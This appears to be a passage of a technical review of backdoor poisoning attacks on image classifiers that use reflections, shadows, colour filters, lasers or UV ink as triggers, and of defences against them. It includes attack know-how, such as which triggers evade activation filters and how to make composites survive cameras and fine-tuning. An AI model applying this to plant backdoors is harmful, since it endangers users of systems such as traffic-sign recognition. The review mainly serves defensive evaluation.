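Research on perception also suggests that people often miss inconsistent lighting, which helps attackers, particularly those who use shadows or lighting as triggers. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001) showed people groups of cubes and asked whether one cube was lit from a different direction, as was the case in half of the groups. When all the cubes faced the same way, people answered correctly about 90% of the time after seeing them for 120 milliseconds. When the cubes pointed in random directions, as objects in real scenes do, accuracy reached only about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

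Ostrovsky and colleagues then edited real photographs so that part of the scene was lit from the wrong direction, on average 90 degrees off. People saw an edited and an unedited photograph one after the other and had to say which had inconsistent lighting. With one second per picture they did no better than chance, and with five seconds they were right 70% of the time. In a preliminary test, people were asked to find the doctored pictures but weren't told to look at the lighting, and their accuracy stayed at chance even with five seconds. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each image and is thinking about its label is in a similar position.

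The visual system may work out the direction of light separately in each part of a scene without comparing the results. Our ancestors lived under a single sun, so they had no need to compare them. Faces may be an exception. People noticed inconsistent lighting on a face in about 0.3 seconds, but took nearly twice as long when the face was upside down, which suggests that familiarity helps. A false shadow on a celebrity's face might therefore be riskier for an attacker than one on a road sign.

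More time and clearer instructions help only a little. In online tests with computer-generated street scenes, viewers knew which lamppost's shadow to check and had unlimited time, but they still accepted 54% of the false shadows. When they judged the reflection of a street sign in the front of a building, their accuracy ranged from 50% to 73%, depending partly on how far the reflection was from its correct position. Large errors are easier to see. People almost always noticed when the shadows of simple drawn objects ran in opposite directions.

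Results are similar for real photographs. Live Science's *Duped by Photoshop* reports that people in one test identified pictures with an altered shadow as fake about 60% of the time, but could say what was wrong less than 40% of the time.

Whether people notice inconsistent lighting also depends heavily on the scene. In *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes*, Tan, Lalonde and colleagues pasted a building from one webcam picture into another of the same place at a different time of day. Five people judged 240 pictures, with up to 10 seconds for each, and were right 68% of the time. They did better when the building was larger. In five example scenes with the same mismatch, an early-afternoon building against a late-afternoon background, the share of people who noticed ranged from none to all. The judges also rejected about 28% of the pictures in which the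 lighting did match.

Cropping a picture tightly around a traffic sign removes the trees, posts and cars whose shadows would show that a false shadow falls the wrong way. Without them, a reviewer has no reason to question it. The false shadow could be large in such a crop, which should make it easier to notice, but the lack of other shadows probably matters more.

These findings are consistent with the traffic-sign test because the tasks differed. The judges in that test only had to notice a faint second picture, which they did well, while people in the perception experiments had to decide whether the light fitted the scene, which they did badly. This suggests that a shadow or a change of light would survive closer inspection than a computed reflection, although the perception experiments used ordinary edited scenes, not poisoned training images.

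### Filters that look inside a trained network

Automatic filters usually train a network on the suspect data, then record its activations, the numbers it computes for each picture just before it gives an answer. If the network uses a different feature to classify poisoned images than it uses for the rest of their class, their activations may differ too.

Activation clustering divides each class into two groups with similar activations and looks for a group that seems out of place. The spectral signature test finds the direction $v$ in which the activations of a class vary most. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$ and $\bar h$ is the class average, the image's score is

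$$s_i = \left((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\right)^2,$$

and the filter removes the images with the highest scores. SPECTRE is a refinement that estimates the normal spread of the activations in a way that a few poisoned images can't easily distort. SCAn tests whether the activations of a class look more like one group or a mixture of two.

Making every poisoned image look different offers only limited protection against these filters. It defeats a program that searches the pixels for a repeated pattern. But a backdoor works only if the network responds to the varied reflections in the same way, and the filters are designed to detect this shared response. Many other attacks, such as the rain attack on crowd counting and the colour shift, don't vary the trigger.

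Natural effects could still be hard for the filters to separate. Photographs of one kind of road sign already range from bright sun to dusk, so the direction of greatest variation may run from light to dark. A spectral test might then remove clean pictures taken at night and leave the poisoned ones. Correct labels make detection harder, because a poisoned image of a speed-limit sign still has all the ordinary features of its class.

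The closest available comparison of these filters used a different kind of trigger, facial accessories such as sunglasses. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) attacked a face-recognition network without mislabelling the training photographs or showing the accessory in them. They instead added faint computed noise to the poisoned photographs that carried features of another person wearing the accessory. With 10% of the target class poisoned and no filter, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time.

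| Filter | Poisoned images removed (%) | Clean images removed (%) | Attack success rate afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 62.16 | 15.77 | 99.7 |
| Spectral signatures | 97.30 | 19.77 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 72.97 | 19.50 | 99.7 |
| SCAn | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |

The percentages fit a total of 37 poisoned photographs. If that total is right, SPECTRE left 10 in the training data, enough to keep the backdoor fully working. The spectral test left one, and the attack failed. Dao and colleagues think a small number of the poisoned images produce most of the backdoor's effect, so removing a majority doesn't help if the filter misses those few. A filter's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it stops an attack. The only reliable check is to retrain on the filtered data and measure the attack's success rate again.

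The spectral test did worse when Nguyen and Tran ran it on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped images from CIFAR-10. The scores of the two groups overlapped completely. However, they controlled the training and designed it to make the backdoor harder to detect, which an attacker who only supplies images can't do. Neither experiment used reflections, rain or lighting, so they show how much these filters' results vary but not which filter would work best on natural effects.

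Other filters use the training loss, which measures how far the network's prediction is from the label. Networks often learn a strong trigger faster than they learn ordinary objects, so the loss on poisoned images can fall unusually early. These filters should work best against dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the loss on a poisoned image of a sign may fall early just because the sign is easy to recognise, as it does for many unpoisoned images.

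### Counting an effect class by class

A single picture of a sign with a reflection on it may look normal, but a clean-label attack has to put reflections on many pictures of one class and few of any other. Liu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate kept rising until they had poisoned 40% of the target class. If reflections are rare in the other classes, that imbalance is much more suspicious than any one picture.

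Reviewers could find it despite their false alarms. With the error rates from the test on traffic signs, they would flag 13.1% of a clean class. In a class with 20% poisoned images, as in the main reflection experiments, they would flag

$$0.20 \times 97.7\% + 0.80 \times 13.1\% \approx 30\%.$$

In samples of 200 pictures per class, that means about 60 flagged pictures in the poisoned class and 26 in each of the others. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the reviewers would have to know to look for reflections, and would have to repeat the check for shadows, rain and any other possible trigger. A program could look for a shift in colour or brightness by comparing the distribution of pixel values in each class.

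A vision-language model could also do the counting by checking whether each picture contains a reflection. It would not need to be very accurate, as long as its error rate was about the same in every class.

The attacker can't easily hide the imbalance. Adding reflections to correctly labelled pictures from all classes would even out the counts, but it would probably weaken the backdoor, as the crowd-counting results with rain suggest. Poisoning a smaller share of the class reduces the imbalance but usually weakens the attack.

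An imbalance can also arise without an attacker, for instance if a shop photographs one product behind glass and the rest on a table. It may still be worth correcting. In one of the face-recognition tests by Dao and colleagues, sunglasses made the network mistake one person for another 26% of the time before anyone had poisoned the data. They think this happened because the second person wore glasses in some of the training photographs. Removing the training pictures that most resembled the trigger sharply reduced the attack's success rate.

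## Do these backdoors fire on real photographs?

No published study seems to have tested these backdoors on photographs taken through real glass, rain or fog, or with a real shadow on the subject. The 2020 reflection attack succeeded 75% to 92% of the time, but the same program computed the reflections in both the training and test images. The rain results have the same weakness.

Researchers have run physical tests with related triggers: worn objects, flickering lamps, coloured filters, laser spots and fluorescent ink. The success rate dropped by a few points in some tests and by more than half in others.

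### What a camera does to a reflection

A composite adds two finished pictures together. In a real photograph, the two scenes mix as light before the camera processes them. For example, when a camera photographs a road sign through a window, light from the sign mixes with the reflection of a bright object on the camera's side of the glass.

A clear pane seen head-on reflects about 8% of the light, 4% at each surface, and lets through at most 92%. This reflection is hard to see unless the camera's side of the pane is brighter than the sign's side. The camera's side is assumed here to be five times as bright.

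Image files don't store amounts of light directly. The camera applies a tone curve, which lightens dark tones, so that the stored brightness is roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. A stored value of 0.50 stands for about 0.22 of the light that would give white, and 0.80 stands for about 0.61. For a sign pixel of 0.50 and a reflected pixel of 0.80, the light reaching the lens is

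$$0.92 \times 0.22 + 0.08 \times 5 \times 0.61 \approx 0.45,$$

and the camera stores it as 0.69. The composite formula with $\alpha = 0.3$ gives 0.74, which is close. The match is worse on darker and paler parts of the sign. The last column of the table assumes that the camera notices the extra light and cuts its exposure by a quarter.

| Sign without reflection | Composite | Real glass | Real glass, lower exposure |
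|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (dark paint) | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 (pale paint) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The composite reflection leaves the difference between dark and pale paint unchanged at 0.60. Behind real glass, the difference falls to 0.30, and then to 0.26 after the exposure is lowered. The real reflection reduces the sign's contrast, while the composite only brightens the sign. The lower exposure also darkens the parts of the sign that the reflection doesn't cover.

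White balance removes the colour of the main light source, so if the camera balances for daylight on the sign, a lamp-lit room reflected in the glass turns orange. The composite doesn't reproduce this because cameras have already balanced its two source pictures separately. Glass also reflects about twice as much light at 60 degrees as it does head-on, and coatings can tint the glass unevenly, so a real reflection may change in strength and colour across the pane. Finally, the camera compresses the file, and compression cut the reflection attack's success to 45% in the earlier test on small images.

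A camera's automatic adjustments also affect other triggers. If a shadow covers most of the frame, automatic exposure brightens the picture and makes the shadow paler. Automatic white balance is designed to remove an even colour cast, which is the whole trigger in a colour-shift attack.

An attacker could add all of these effects to the program that makes the composites. The published reflection attack already simulates lens blur and varies the reflection's strength, but it leaves out exposure, white balance and the tone curve.

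### Printed pictures, photographed again

The closest thing to a camera test of a reflection trigger used printed images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, trained backdoored networks on images of dog breeds and types of food, then degraded the triggered test images. Blur, compression and noise did the most damage to triggers that change a picture only slightly. Heavy blur also defeated visible triggers with a fixed pattern or position.

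They then printed triggered images and photographed the prints with a phone. The table gives attack success rates (%) for some of the triggers.

| Trigger | Dogs, original file | Dogs, photographed print | Food, original file | Food, photographed print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 2 | 100 | 10 |
| Blended image | 97 | 26 | 93 | 27 |
| Stripes | 84 | not tested | 95 | 0 |
| Slight warping | 100 | 74 | 35 | 87 |
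| Flower (dogs) or strawberry (food) | 95 | 95 | 87 | 80 |

The blended image is the trigger most like a reflection, and it lost about 70 points. The warping figures look good only because those networks were failing even on prints without a trigger, correctly classifying just 40% of the dog prints and 16% of the food prints. The flower and the strawberry were the researchers' own triggers, which an image generator had painted into each picture in a different size and position.

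The test was small, with three printed pictures per class. The published rates are consistent with totals of 42 pictures of dogs and 30 of dishes. The networks tested on the prints were probably trained on more poisoned data than those in the columns for original files (10% of the training set instead of 5%), which should have helped the attack.

Photographing a printed image loses more detail than photographing a real scene, because the ink and paper lose some before the camera does. The blended trigger was also a single fixed picture, while the reflection attack trained on many reflections of varying strength and blur, so it might be more robust. Even so, a fall from 97% to 26% is a good reason not to assume that a faint overlay survives a camera.

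A backdoor can also fail to fire when the trigger differs slightly from the one the network learned. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Yiming Li and others, who found that backdoors are sensitive to changes in a trigger's position or strength at test time. The attacker doesn't control either one in a real reflection, because they depend on where the camera is and how bright each side of the glass is when the photo is taken.

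### Sunglasses and scarves on real faces

Solid objects work much better as triggers in real photographs. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. In most of them the volunteer wore one of seven triggers, such as sunglasses, a bandana, a temporary tattoo or clip-on earrings. The researchers took photographs showing one of these triggers, relabelled them as the target person, and made them a quarter of the whole training set.

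On one standard network, six of the seven triggers worked at least 98% of the time. An unpoisoned network named the target person in 10% of the same kind of photographs, the rate expected by chance with ten people. The attack kept working when the researchers blurred or compressed the test photographs or added noise to them, even when these changes noticeably lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary faces. Sunglasses and bandanas, the largest triggers, were affected least.

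The earrings worked only 69% of the time because the network relied much more on the middle of the face than on its edges. When the researchers edited the earrings onto the face, their success rate rose to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the sunglasses' success rate to 81%. A reflection could likewise work less often if it falls beside a sign instead of across it.

In one of their experiments, the researchers pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto the training photographs by computer, then tested the network on people who were really wearing them. The success rate was about the same as on pasted test images. So a backdoor trained on composites can fire on real objects, at least when the composites look enough like them. A reflection, unlike a pair of sunglasses, is not dark or sharp-edged, and its appearance changes with the light.

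The conditions also favored the attacker. The same ten people appeared in training and testing, the same model of phone took all the pictures, and the poisoning rate was many times higher than in the reflection attack.

### Lamps that flicker too fast to see

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest drop from simulation to reality. Its trigger relies on phone cameras recording a picture one line of pixels at a time. If a lamp flickers a few hundred times a second, people see steady light, but some lines collect more light than others, so the photograph has stripes. The lamp in the experiments had red, green and blue LEDs that flickered at different rates, which coloured the stripes.

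The victim registers with a face-recognition system in a room lit by this lamp, so the stored photograph has stripes. The attacker later stands under a lamp with the same settings and has up to three attempts to pass as the victim.

In simulation, the researchers drew the stripes on public photographs. Coloured stripes fooled three face-verification systems, two of them commercial, 82% to 88% of the time. The physical test used five people, who made ten attacker-victim pairs, and two phones, with the lamp half a metre away. The attack worked on one to four of the ten pairs (10% to 40%), depending on the phone, the system and the type of stripe. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, but the drop from simulation is still too large to be chance. Without the lamp, no attacker passed as anyone else.

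The attack's success depended heavily on distance. In the combination tested further, it succeeded 20% of the time with the lamp a metre from the phone and failed at a metre and a half.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from sensor noise, automatic exposure, and differences between their own pictures and the public photographs on which they had tuned the lamp. Exposure could matter because the phones in the physical test set their own, while the simulation assumed that each line collects light for 1/200 of a second. The red LED flickers 446 times a second, so it completes about 2.2 cycles in that time, and some lines catch an extra flash. If a phone set the exposure to 1/223 of a second instead, every line would collect exactly two cycles of red light and the red stripes would disappear.

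The physical test used ready-made face-verification systems that nobody had retrained on striped photographs, so it did not involve a backdoor by the definition used here. The stripes made two different faces look alike to an ordinary network. Li and colleagues did retrain a network in another part of the study, where coloured stripes worked 86% to 89% of the time, but those stripes were all computed. The physical result therefore shows how much of an optical signal a camera can destroy, but it is weaker evidence of how well a trained backdoor would have detected the remaining signal.

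Ordinary lighting can produce a similar signal. In simulation, lamps flickering at the standard mains frequencies of 50 or 60 Hz also fooled the system fairly often. A backdoor trained on stripes might therefore go off by accident in an office.

### A coloured filter over the camera

Two of the researchers behind the colour-shift attack later adapted it for outdoor use. In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2025), Jiang, Li and colleagues used a coloured filter in front of a car's camera as the trigger. They again relabelled 5% of the training images and shifted their colours, here by at most 15% of full brightness per channel.

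The attack succeeded 96.5% to 98.8% of the time on computed test images, across two datasets and two networks. With three real filters, it succeeded 90.5% to 96.2% of the time, a drop of 2 to 7 percentage points in each setting.

The real filters worked better than the physics would suggest. A real filter can only remove light, so it leaves black paint black, while the computed trigger adds colour to every pixel, including the black ones. White balance should also have weakened the tint. Perhaps the networks had learned to respond to a rough overall colour, which both methods produce. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they matched the shifts used in training to the three filters, so it is hard to tell how much the computed and real tints differed.

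#### Keeping other filters from setting it off

If a network sees only one tint during training, always with the target label, it can learn to associate any tint with the target class rather than that specific one. To prevent this, the researchers added another 5% of images with random colour shifts and kept their correct labels. These images train the network to ignore most tints.

The extra training images cut the rate at which random filters set off the backdoor from 76% on Chinese signs and 82% on German signs to below 0.1% on both. The success rate with the right filter fell by less than a percentage point. Accuracy on clean images rose by about 1.5 points, since the extra images made the network better at recognizing signs in unusual light.

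These random filters were all simulated, so the backdoor was not tested with the wrong physical filter in front of the camera. That test would matter because a real filter's effect varies with the light, and the attacker needs the backdoor to fire for the right filter at both noon and dusk, but not for any other filter. This would be even harder with reflections, because an attacker can buy the same filter again but can't arrange for the same reflection to appear in a window.

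The physical results have other gaps. The researchers don't say how many filtered photographs they took, or how often an unpoisoned network predicts the target class for photographs taken through the same filters. Four clean-accuracy figures for one network and dataset are identical to those for another, which looks like a copying error, though most of the success rates differ.

The researchers also took 1,000 photographs of ten real signs to test a companion attack that used chipped paint as the trigger. Its success rate fell from 96–99.7% on computed images to 91.5–93.5% on the photographs.

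### Laser spots on road signs

*LASERGUIDER* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of real sign photographs for any of these optical triggers, with 676. One person pointed a red, green or blue laser at a street sign from more than 30 metres away, and another photographed the sign with a phone from 5 to 30 metres. The laser spots in the training images were all drawn. The researchers added them to 5% of a set of 16,130 images of Chinese signs and relabelled those images.

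With the first version of the drawn spots, the backdoor worked less than 40% of the time. Those spots always sat in the centre of the sign, while the real ones landed in various places. Placing the drawn spots at random improved the results greatly. On a second type of network, for example, it raised success with the green laser from 52% to 88%. The researchers then adjusted the spots' size, transparency and central brightness, and reached 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. An unpoisoned network never gave the target class on these photographs, so the backdoor accounts for all of these successes.

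The final figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers tuned and tested on the same real photographs. They trained networks with different values for each setting, kept whichever value did best on those photographs, and then reported that result. Settings chosen on one network also worked on three others, with success rates between 71% and 99.5%, but this test also reused the same photographs instead of ones that had played no part in the tuning.

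Surprisingly, the attack got weaker when the researchers replaced 10 to 50 of the drawn spots in the training images with photographs of real ones. They think the drawn spots covered a wider range of positions and strengths than a few dozen photographs could. If so, an attacker who wants a trigger to work in the real world may do better with varied composites than with a few real photographs.

The camera contributed to the failures as much as the network did. Some spots were too bright or too dim for the network to recognise. One overexposed blue spot looked like the slanted arrow on another sign, and the network gave that sign's label instead of the attacker's.

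### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *FRBAT* (2026), painted signs with ink that is transparent except under ultraviolet light. They trained four networks on images with glowing green patches drawn on them, and the attack's success rate on digital test images averaged about 97% on each of three datasets. In the physical test, they lit a sign on a tripod with a 120-watt lamp, at distances of 1 to 4 metres and angles of up to 25 degrees to either side.

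At night the attack worked 90% to 100% of the time up to 3 metres, and 50% to 100% at 4 metres. By day it worked 90% to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres. At 3 and 4 metres in daylight the pattern wasn't clearly visible, and the researchers marked those positions as not applicable, though for an attacker they are failures. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so a trigger that works only within that distance comes too late to affect most driving decisions. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per position.

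Yuan and colleagues had reported better results in 2025, using ink that glows red. With the lamp and camera both 5 metres from the sign, their attack worked at least 94% of the time on 104 photographs. To prepare for changing conditions, they had photographed the glowing ink in different light and at different distances, and generated images in between. They also assumed that the attacker controls the whole training process.

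The brightness of the surroundings probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues ran their main tests at 1,000 lux, about as bright as a very dull day. At 3,000 lux, the success rate on three of their models fell from 96–100% to 84–90%. Open daylight is usually above 10,000 lux. In a separate test in sunny weather, the success rate on the same models was 94–96%, between the results for 1,000 and 2,000 lux, so the sign was probably in shade.

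They also tested the attack in real bad weather. It succeeded 89% to 93% of the time in rain and 88% to 92% in fog, compared with 96% to 100% under cloud. The weather interfered with a different trigger and did not itself set off the backdoor, but the results show that rain and fog change a photograph enough to weaken a bright, well-prepared signal.

### Which of these count as natural effects?

The coloured filter comes closest. Evening light, tinted glass or a badly set camera can produce much the same picture, although the attacker still has to attach something to the car. The filter and the phone-light test from the colour-shift study are the best evidence that a backdoor based on light or colour can work in front of a camera, though that study did not report how many photographs it used.

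Stripes from a flickering lamp are a borderline case, since office lighting sometimes causes them too. Laser spots and glowing ink are optical triggers but not natural ones. They need special equipment and would look suspicious on a road sign. Sunglasses, bandanas and chipped paint are ordinary, but none of them is an effect of light or weather.

None of the tests used a reflection, a raindrop, fog or a cast shadow as the trigger. Li et al. and Jiang et al. both class the reflection attack as digital. Jiang et al. say that digital attacks are less effective in the physical world, but neither team tested this by photographing a reflection.

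Evidence from other triggers is mixed. Laser spots and glowing ink are bright and cover a small area, and an attacker can aim them. A reflection is usually faint and spread out, like the blended images that mostly failed after printing. But the reflection attack trains on many reflections of varying blur and strength, and similar variety restored the laser attack's success. A backdoor triggered by real reflections would probably lose much of its 75% to 92% success rate, though it might still work often enough to be a concern. A backdoor triggered by cast shadows should lose less, because they are large and have clear shapes, but nobody has yet trained one.

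### What a proper test would need

Much of the material for such a test already exists. People who write software to remove reflections, raindrops, shadows or fog have published collections of paired photographs that show the same scene with and without the effect. For reflections, they photograph a scene through a pane of glass and then again without the glass. For raindrops, they use a clean pane and a wet one. For shadows, they move the object that blocks the light, and for fog, they can use a fog machine. As of late 2026, no backdoor study appears to have used any of these collections as its test set.

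One reason may be that the collections show postcards, toys, gardens and streets, while most backdoored networks classify traffic signs or faces. A researcher could train the network on everyday objects from the collections, or photograph real signs through real windows. An easier, partly computed method is to put a black cloth behind the glass so that the camera records only the reflection, then use a program to add that recording to any test image, ideally before the tone curve is applied. The reflection's blur and uneven tint would be real, although its mixing with the image would still be computed.

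A pair of photographs, one with the glass and one without, is better evidence than a single photograph. If the network classifies the sign correctly without the glass and outputs the target class with it, the glass caused the change. The test still needs an unpoisoned network as a control, run on the same photographs, because the glass might cause the same error without a backdoor.

The researcher should also make a composite from each photograph taken without the glass and run it through the same poisoned network. With the same signs and camera settings, this would show how much the attack's success rate differs between composites and real reflections. Comparing a published success rate for one dataset with the rate on photographs of something else can't separate the effect of the camera from the effect of new subjects.

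The attacker's settings must be final before anyone scores the photographs, and in the laser study they were not. Photographs in which the effect is too faint to see should count as failures, which the ink study did not do for its daytime positions. With 100 independent photographs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Pictures taken through one window are not independent, because they share the same glass and much of the same reflection, so it is better to take a few pictures through each of many windows.

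A test on real photographs needs two sets of reflections. The first should contain the kind the attacker trained on, such as a particular object placed so that it reflects in the glass, and is used to measure the attack success rate. The second should contain whatever ordinary windows happen to reflect, and shows how often the backdoor would fire by accident. If the two rates are similar, the network has learned to respond to reflections in general, and the owner would probably discover the backdoor the first time someone tried the system behind a window.

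## Which defences remove these backdoors?

In 2020 Liu and colleagues reported that their reflection backdoor resisted the defences they tried. Later researchers removed most of it by retraining more of the network on a small set of clean images. All these tests used computer-generated reflections and fairly small networks.

### The first repairs

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little longer on clean images, so that it stops responding to the trigger. Liu and colleagues set aside 10% of the clean German sign images and used them to train only the last layer, which turns the features that earlier layers detect into a class. After 15 passes through the data, the reflection attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time, down from about 92%. The noise-and-patch attack's success rate fell from 78% to 20% after one pass, and the stripe attack's fell from 73% to 25% after four.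 Liu and colleagues think fine-tuning easily erases artificial patterns, whereas reflections are harder to erase because they are a natural and basic kind of feature.

Liu and colleagues also tried pruning inactive neurons from one late layer. The noise-and-patch attack's success rate fell to 8.3% when they removed 60% of the neurons, and the stripe attack's fell to 16.5% when they removed 50%. The reflection attack stayed much stronger until they removed 80%. Neurons that detect a reflected outline probably also respond to ordinary outlines, so pruning would tend to keep them.

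Neural Cleanse looks for a class that every image can be pushed into with an unusually small change. This method suits a patch better than a reflection that covers the whole image. It did not flag the backdoored networks on any of the five datasets.

### Taking the reflections out

A model owner who suspects reflection triggers can run the images through a reflection-removal network, which is trained to separate a scene from the reflection over it. Liu and colleagues say they cleaned the poisoned training images this way and retrained the backdoored network. For comparison, they removed the stripes by subtracting the exact wave that the attack had added.

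| Dataset | Reflection attack, before removal | Reflection attack, after removal | Stripes attack, after removal | Striped-data network's errors on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 91.67 | 85.01 | 17.29 | 17.36 |
| Belgian signs | 85.70 | 77.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Chinese signs | 91.70 | 83.09 | 6.10 | 6.03 |
| Celebrity faces | 81.30 | 68.42 | 8.34 | 8.30 |
| ImageNet objects, ResNet-34 | 82.11 | 36.93 | 8.45 | 8.59 |
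| ImageNet objects, DenseNet-121 | 75.16 | 28.07 | 7.37 | 7.77 |

Removal lowered the reflection attack's success rate by 7 to 13 points on signs and faces, but by 45 and 47 points on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues suspect that ImageNet pictures contain a lot of natural noise, which weakens every trigger and makes it easier to remove. Their other results don't clearly support this. After removal, the noise-and-patch attack's success rate was 18% and 13% on ImageNet, compared with 8% to 18% on the three sets of signs.

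The removal program may have worked better on ImageNet. Such programs usually learn from photographs of everyday scenes, and ImageNet images are closer to these than tight crops of signs or faces are. Running the program on whole street photographs before cropping out the signs would test this explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the reflections strong enough to survive removal, but they did not try it.

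The last two columns of the table are almost equal, which helps settle how the researchers counted successes. Subtracting the exact stripes restores the original picture, so the network should make only its usual errors. If only answers in the target class counted as successes, the figure for German signs would be about 1.4%, assuming the 17% of errors were spread evenly over the 12 wrong classes. The published 17.29% makes sense only if every wrong answer counted, as in the instructions released with the code. The match between the columns also suggests that the researchers removed the trigger from the test pictures, not just from the training data.

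The 37% and 28% on ImageNet are therefore probably error rates too. The same networks misclassified 10% and 7% of ordinary images, so removing the reflections restored most of the correct answers. On German signs, the program left enough of the reflection to cause errors. Damage to the pictures can't explain the 85%, because accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at 86%.

The fine-tuning result may have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that unpoisoned networks misclassified 33% to 59% of pictures with computed reflections. If Liu and colleagues counted every error, even a fully repaired network might have scored in that range, not far below the 60% they reported.

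### Denoising and mixup

Liu and colleagues also tried JPEG compression and three other filters on the test pictures. Quilting rebuilds a picture from small pieces of clean ones, total variation denoising smooths out small fluctuations, and quantisation reduces the number of brightness levels. In a separate test they retrained the network on the poisoned data with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

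| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.30 | 91.67 |
| Quilting | 11.35 | 89.09 |
| Total variation denoising | 85.43 | 89.84 |
| JPEG compression | 86.57 | 90.98 |
| Quantisation | 86.30 | 91.01 |
| Mixup | 87.79 | 87.08 |

The paper labels these results as Chinese signs, but they are almost certainly for German signs. The figures in the first row match those for the German signs, whereas clean accuracy on the Chinese signs was 95.01%.

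No method lowered the attack's success rate by even 5 percentage points. Quilting made the network misclassify 89% of ordinary signs, so its result is weak evidence about the backdoor. The other filters mostly remove fine detail and leave a reflection's large shapes. Jiang and colleagues found JPEG compression much more damaging to reflections, but their images were only 32 pixels wide, compared with 224 here.

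### Retraining more than the last layer

Much of the apparent resistance comes from training only the last layer. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared this with fine-tuning the whole network on CIFAR-10. Their reflection attack succeeded 79.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 77.0% after they trained only the final classifier, and 12.4% after they trained the whole network. The earlier layers detect the reflection, so the backdoor can survive if they stay unchanged.

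The trigger in that benchmark was a small patch with a reflection in it, not a reflection across the whole picture, which limits the comparison with Refool. In another test, Pang and colleagues started with an attack success rate of 99.8%. Pruning and then fine-tuning the network lowered it by 89 points, and adversarial retraining, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, lowered it by 90. Shrinking and re-enlarging the test pictures lowered it by only 5. They warn that repairing a network in these ways can also greatly reduce its accuracy on clean pictures.

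*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested stronger repairs on Refool, using clean images equal to 5% of the training data. Its learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, started at 0.1, compared with the 0.0001 Liu and colleagues had used. Fine-tuning alone now cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 14%.

The method that gives the paper its name adds a second round of training:

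1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. This copy is the teacher.
2. Train the original network on the same images, penalising both wrong answers and any difference between its attention maps and the teacher's.

An attention map shows how active a layer is at each position in the picture. If $F_i$ is the output of channel $i$, the map is $A=\sum_i |F_i|^2$. With $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the network under repair, training minimises

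$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \beta \sum_l \left\| \frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|} - \frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|} \right\|,$$

where $l$ runs over three depths in the network and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second penalty. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger. Because the map adds up all the channels, matching it also adjusts neurons that clean images barely activate, including some that serve the backdoor.

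In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the method by also matching the relations between maps at different depths. They tested it against Refool on CIFAR-10, again with 5% clean data. The table shows both studies' results as percentages.

| Repair | German signs, attack success | German signs, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
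|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.16 | 82.38 | 100.00 | 82.22 |
| Fine-tuning | 14.38 | 80.34 | 5.96 | 80.23 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 63.49 | 80.64 | not tested | not tested |
| Mode connectivity repair | 8.76 | 78.84 | 8.94 | 79.99 |
| Attention distillation | 3.18 | 80.73 | 4.02 | 80.87 |
| Attention relation graphs | not tested | not tested | 3.12 | 81.67 |

Mode connectivity repair trains a series of networks between two copies of the backdoored network and keeps one from the series. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, every repaired network predicted the target class less than 10% of the time, which is below the rate for random guessing.

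Pruning was the exception, at 63%. *Neural Attention Distillation* attributes this to the small number of neurons in the last convolutional layer, where the same neurons probably served both ordinary recognition and the backdoor. Pang and colleagues got much better results from pruning, but they used different networks and a smaller trigger.

The owner also needs images known to be clean. When these amounted to 1% of the training data instead of 5%, attention distillation left an average success rate of 36% across six attacks, including Refool.

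### Has the claim of resistance held?

The 2020 result has not held up for reflections in small classifiers. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate removed most of the backdoor, and attention distillation removed nearly all of it while lowering clean accuracy by less than 2 points. The 2020 result is still a useful warning to developers who download a trained network and retrain only its last layer.

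The repairs may not work as well on larger tasks. In a newer review of 183 papers on defences, Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet set. In their own tests on full ImageNet, attention distillation severely reduced accuracy on clean images. Only Metasift, which their review lists as a defence applied before training, kept accuracy high while stopping nearly all the attacks. None of the five attacks in these tests used a reflection, weather or lighting.

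The review also found that only about 58% of the proposed defences accounted for an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The reflection tests described here used the standard attack. An attacker who expected fine-tuning might, for example, choose reflections that survive it.

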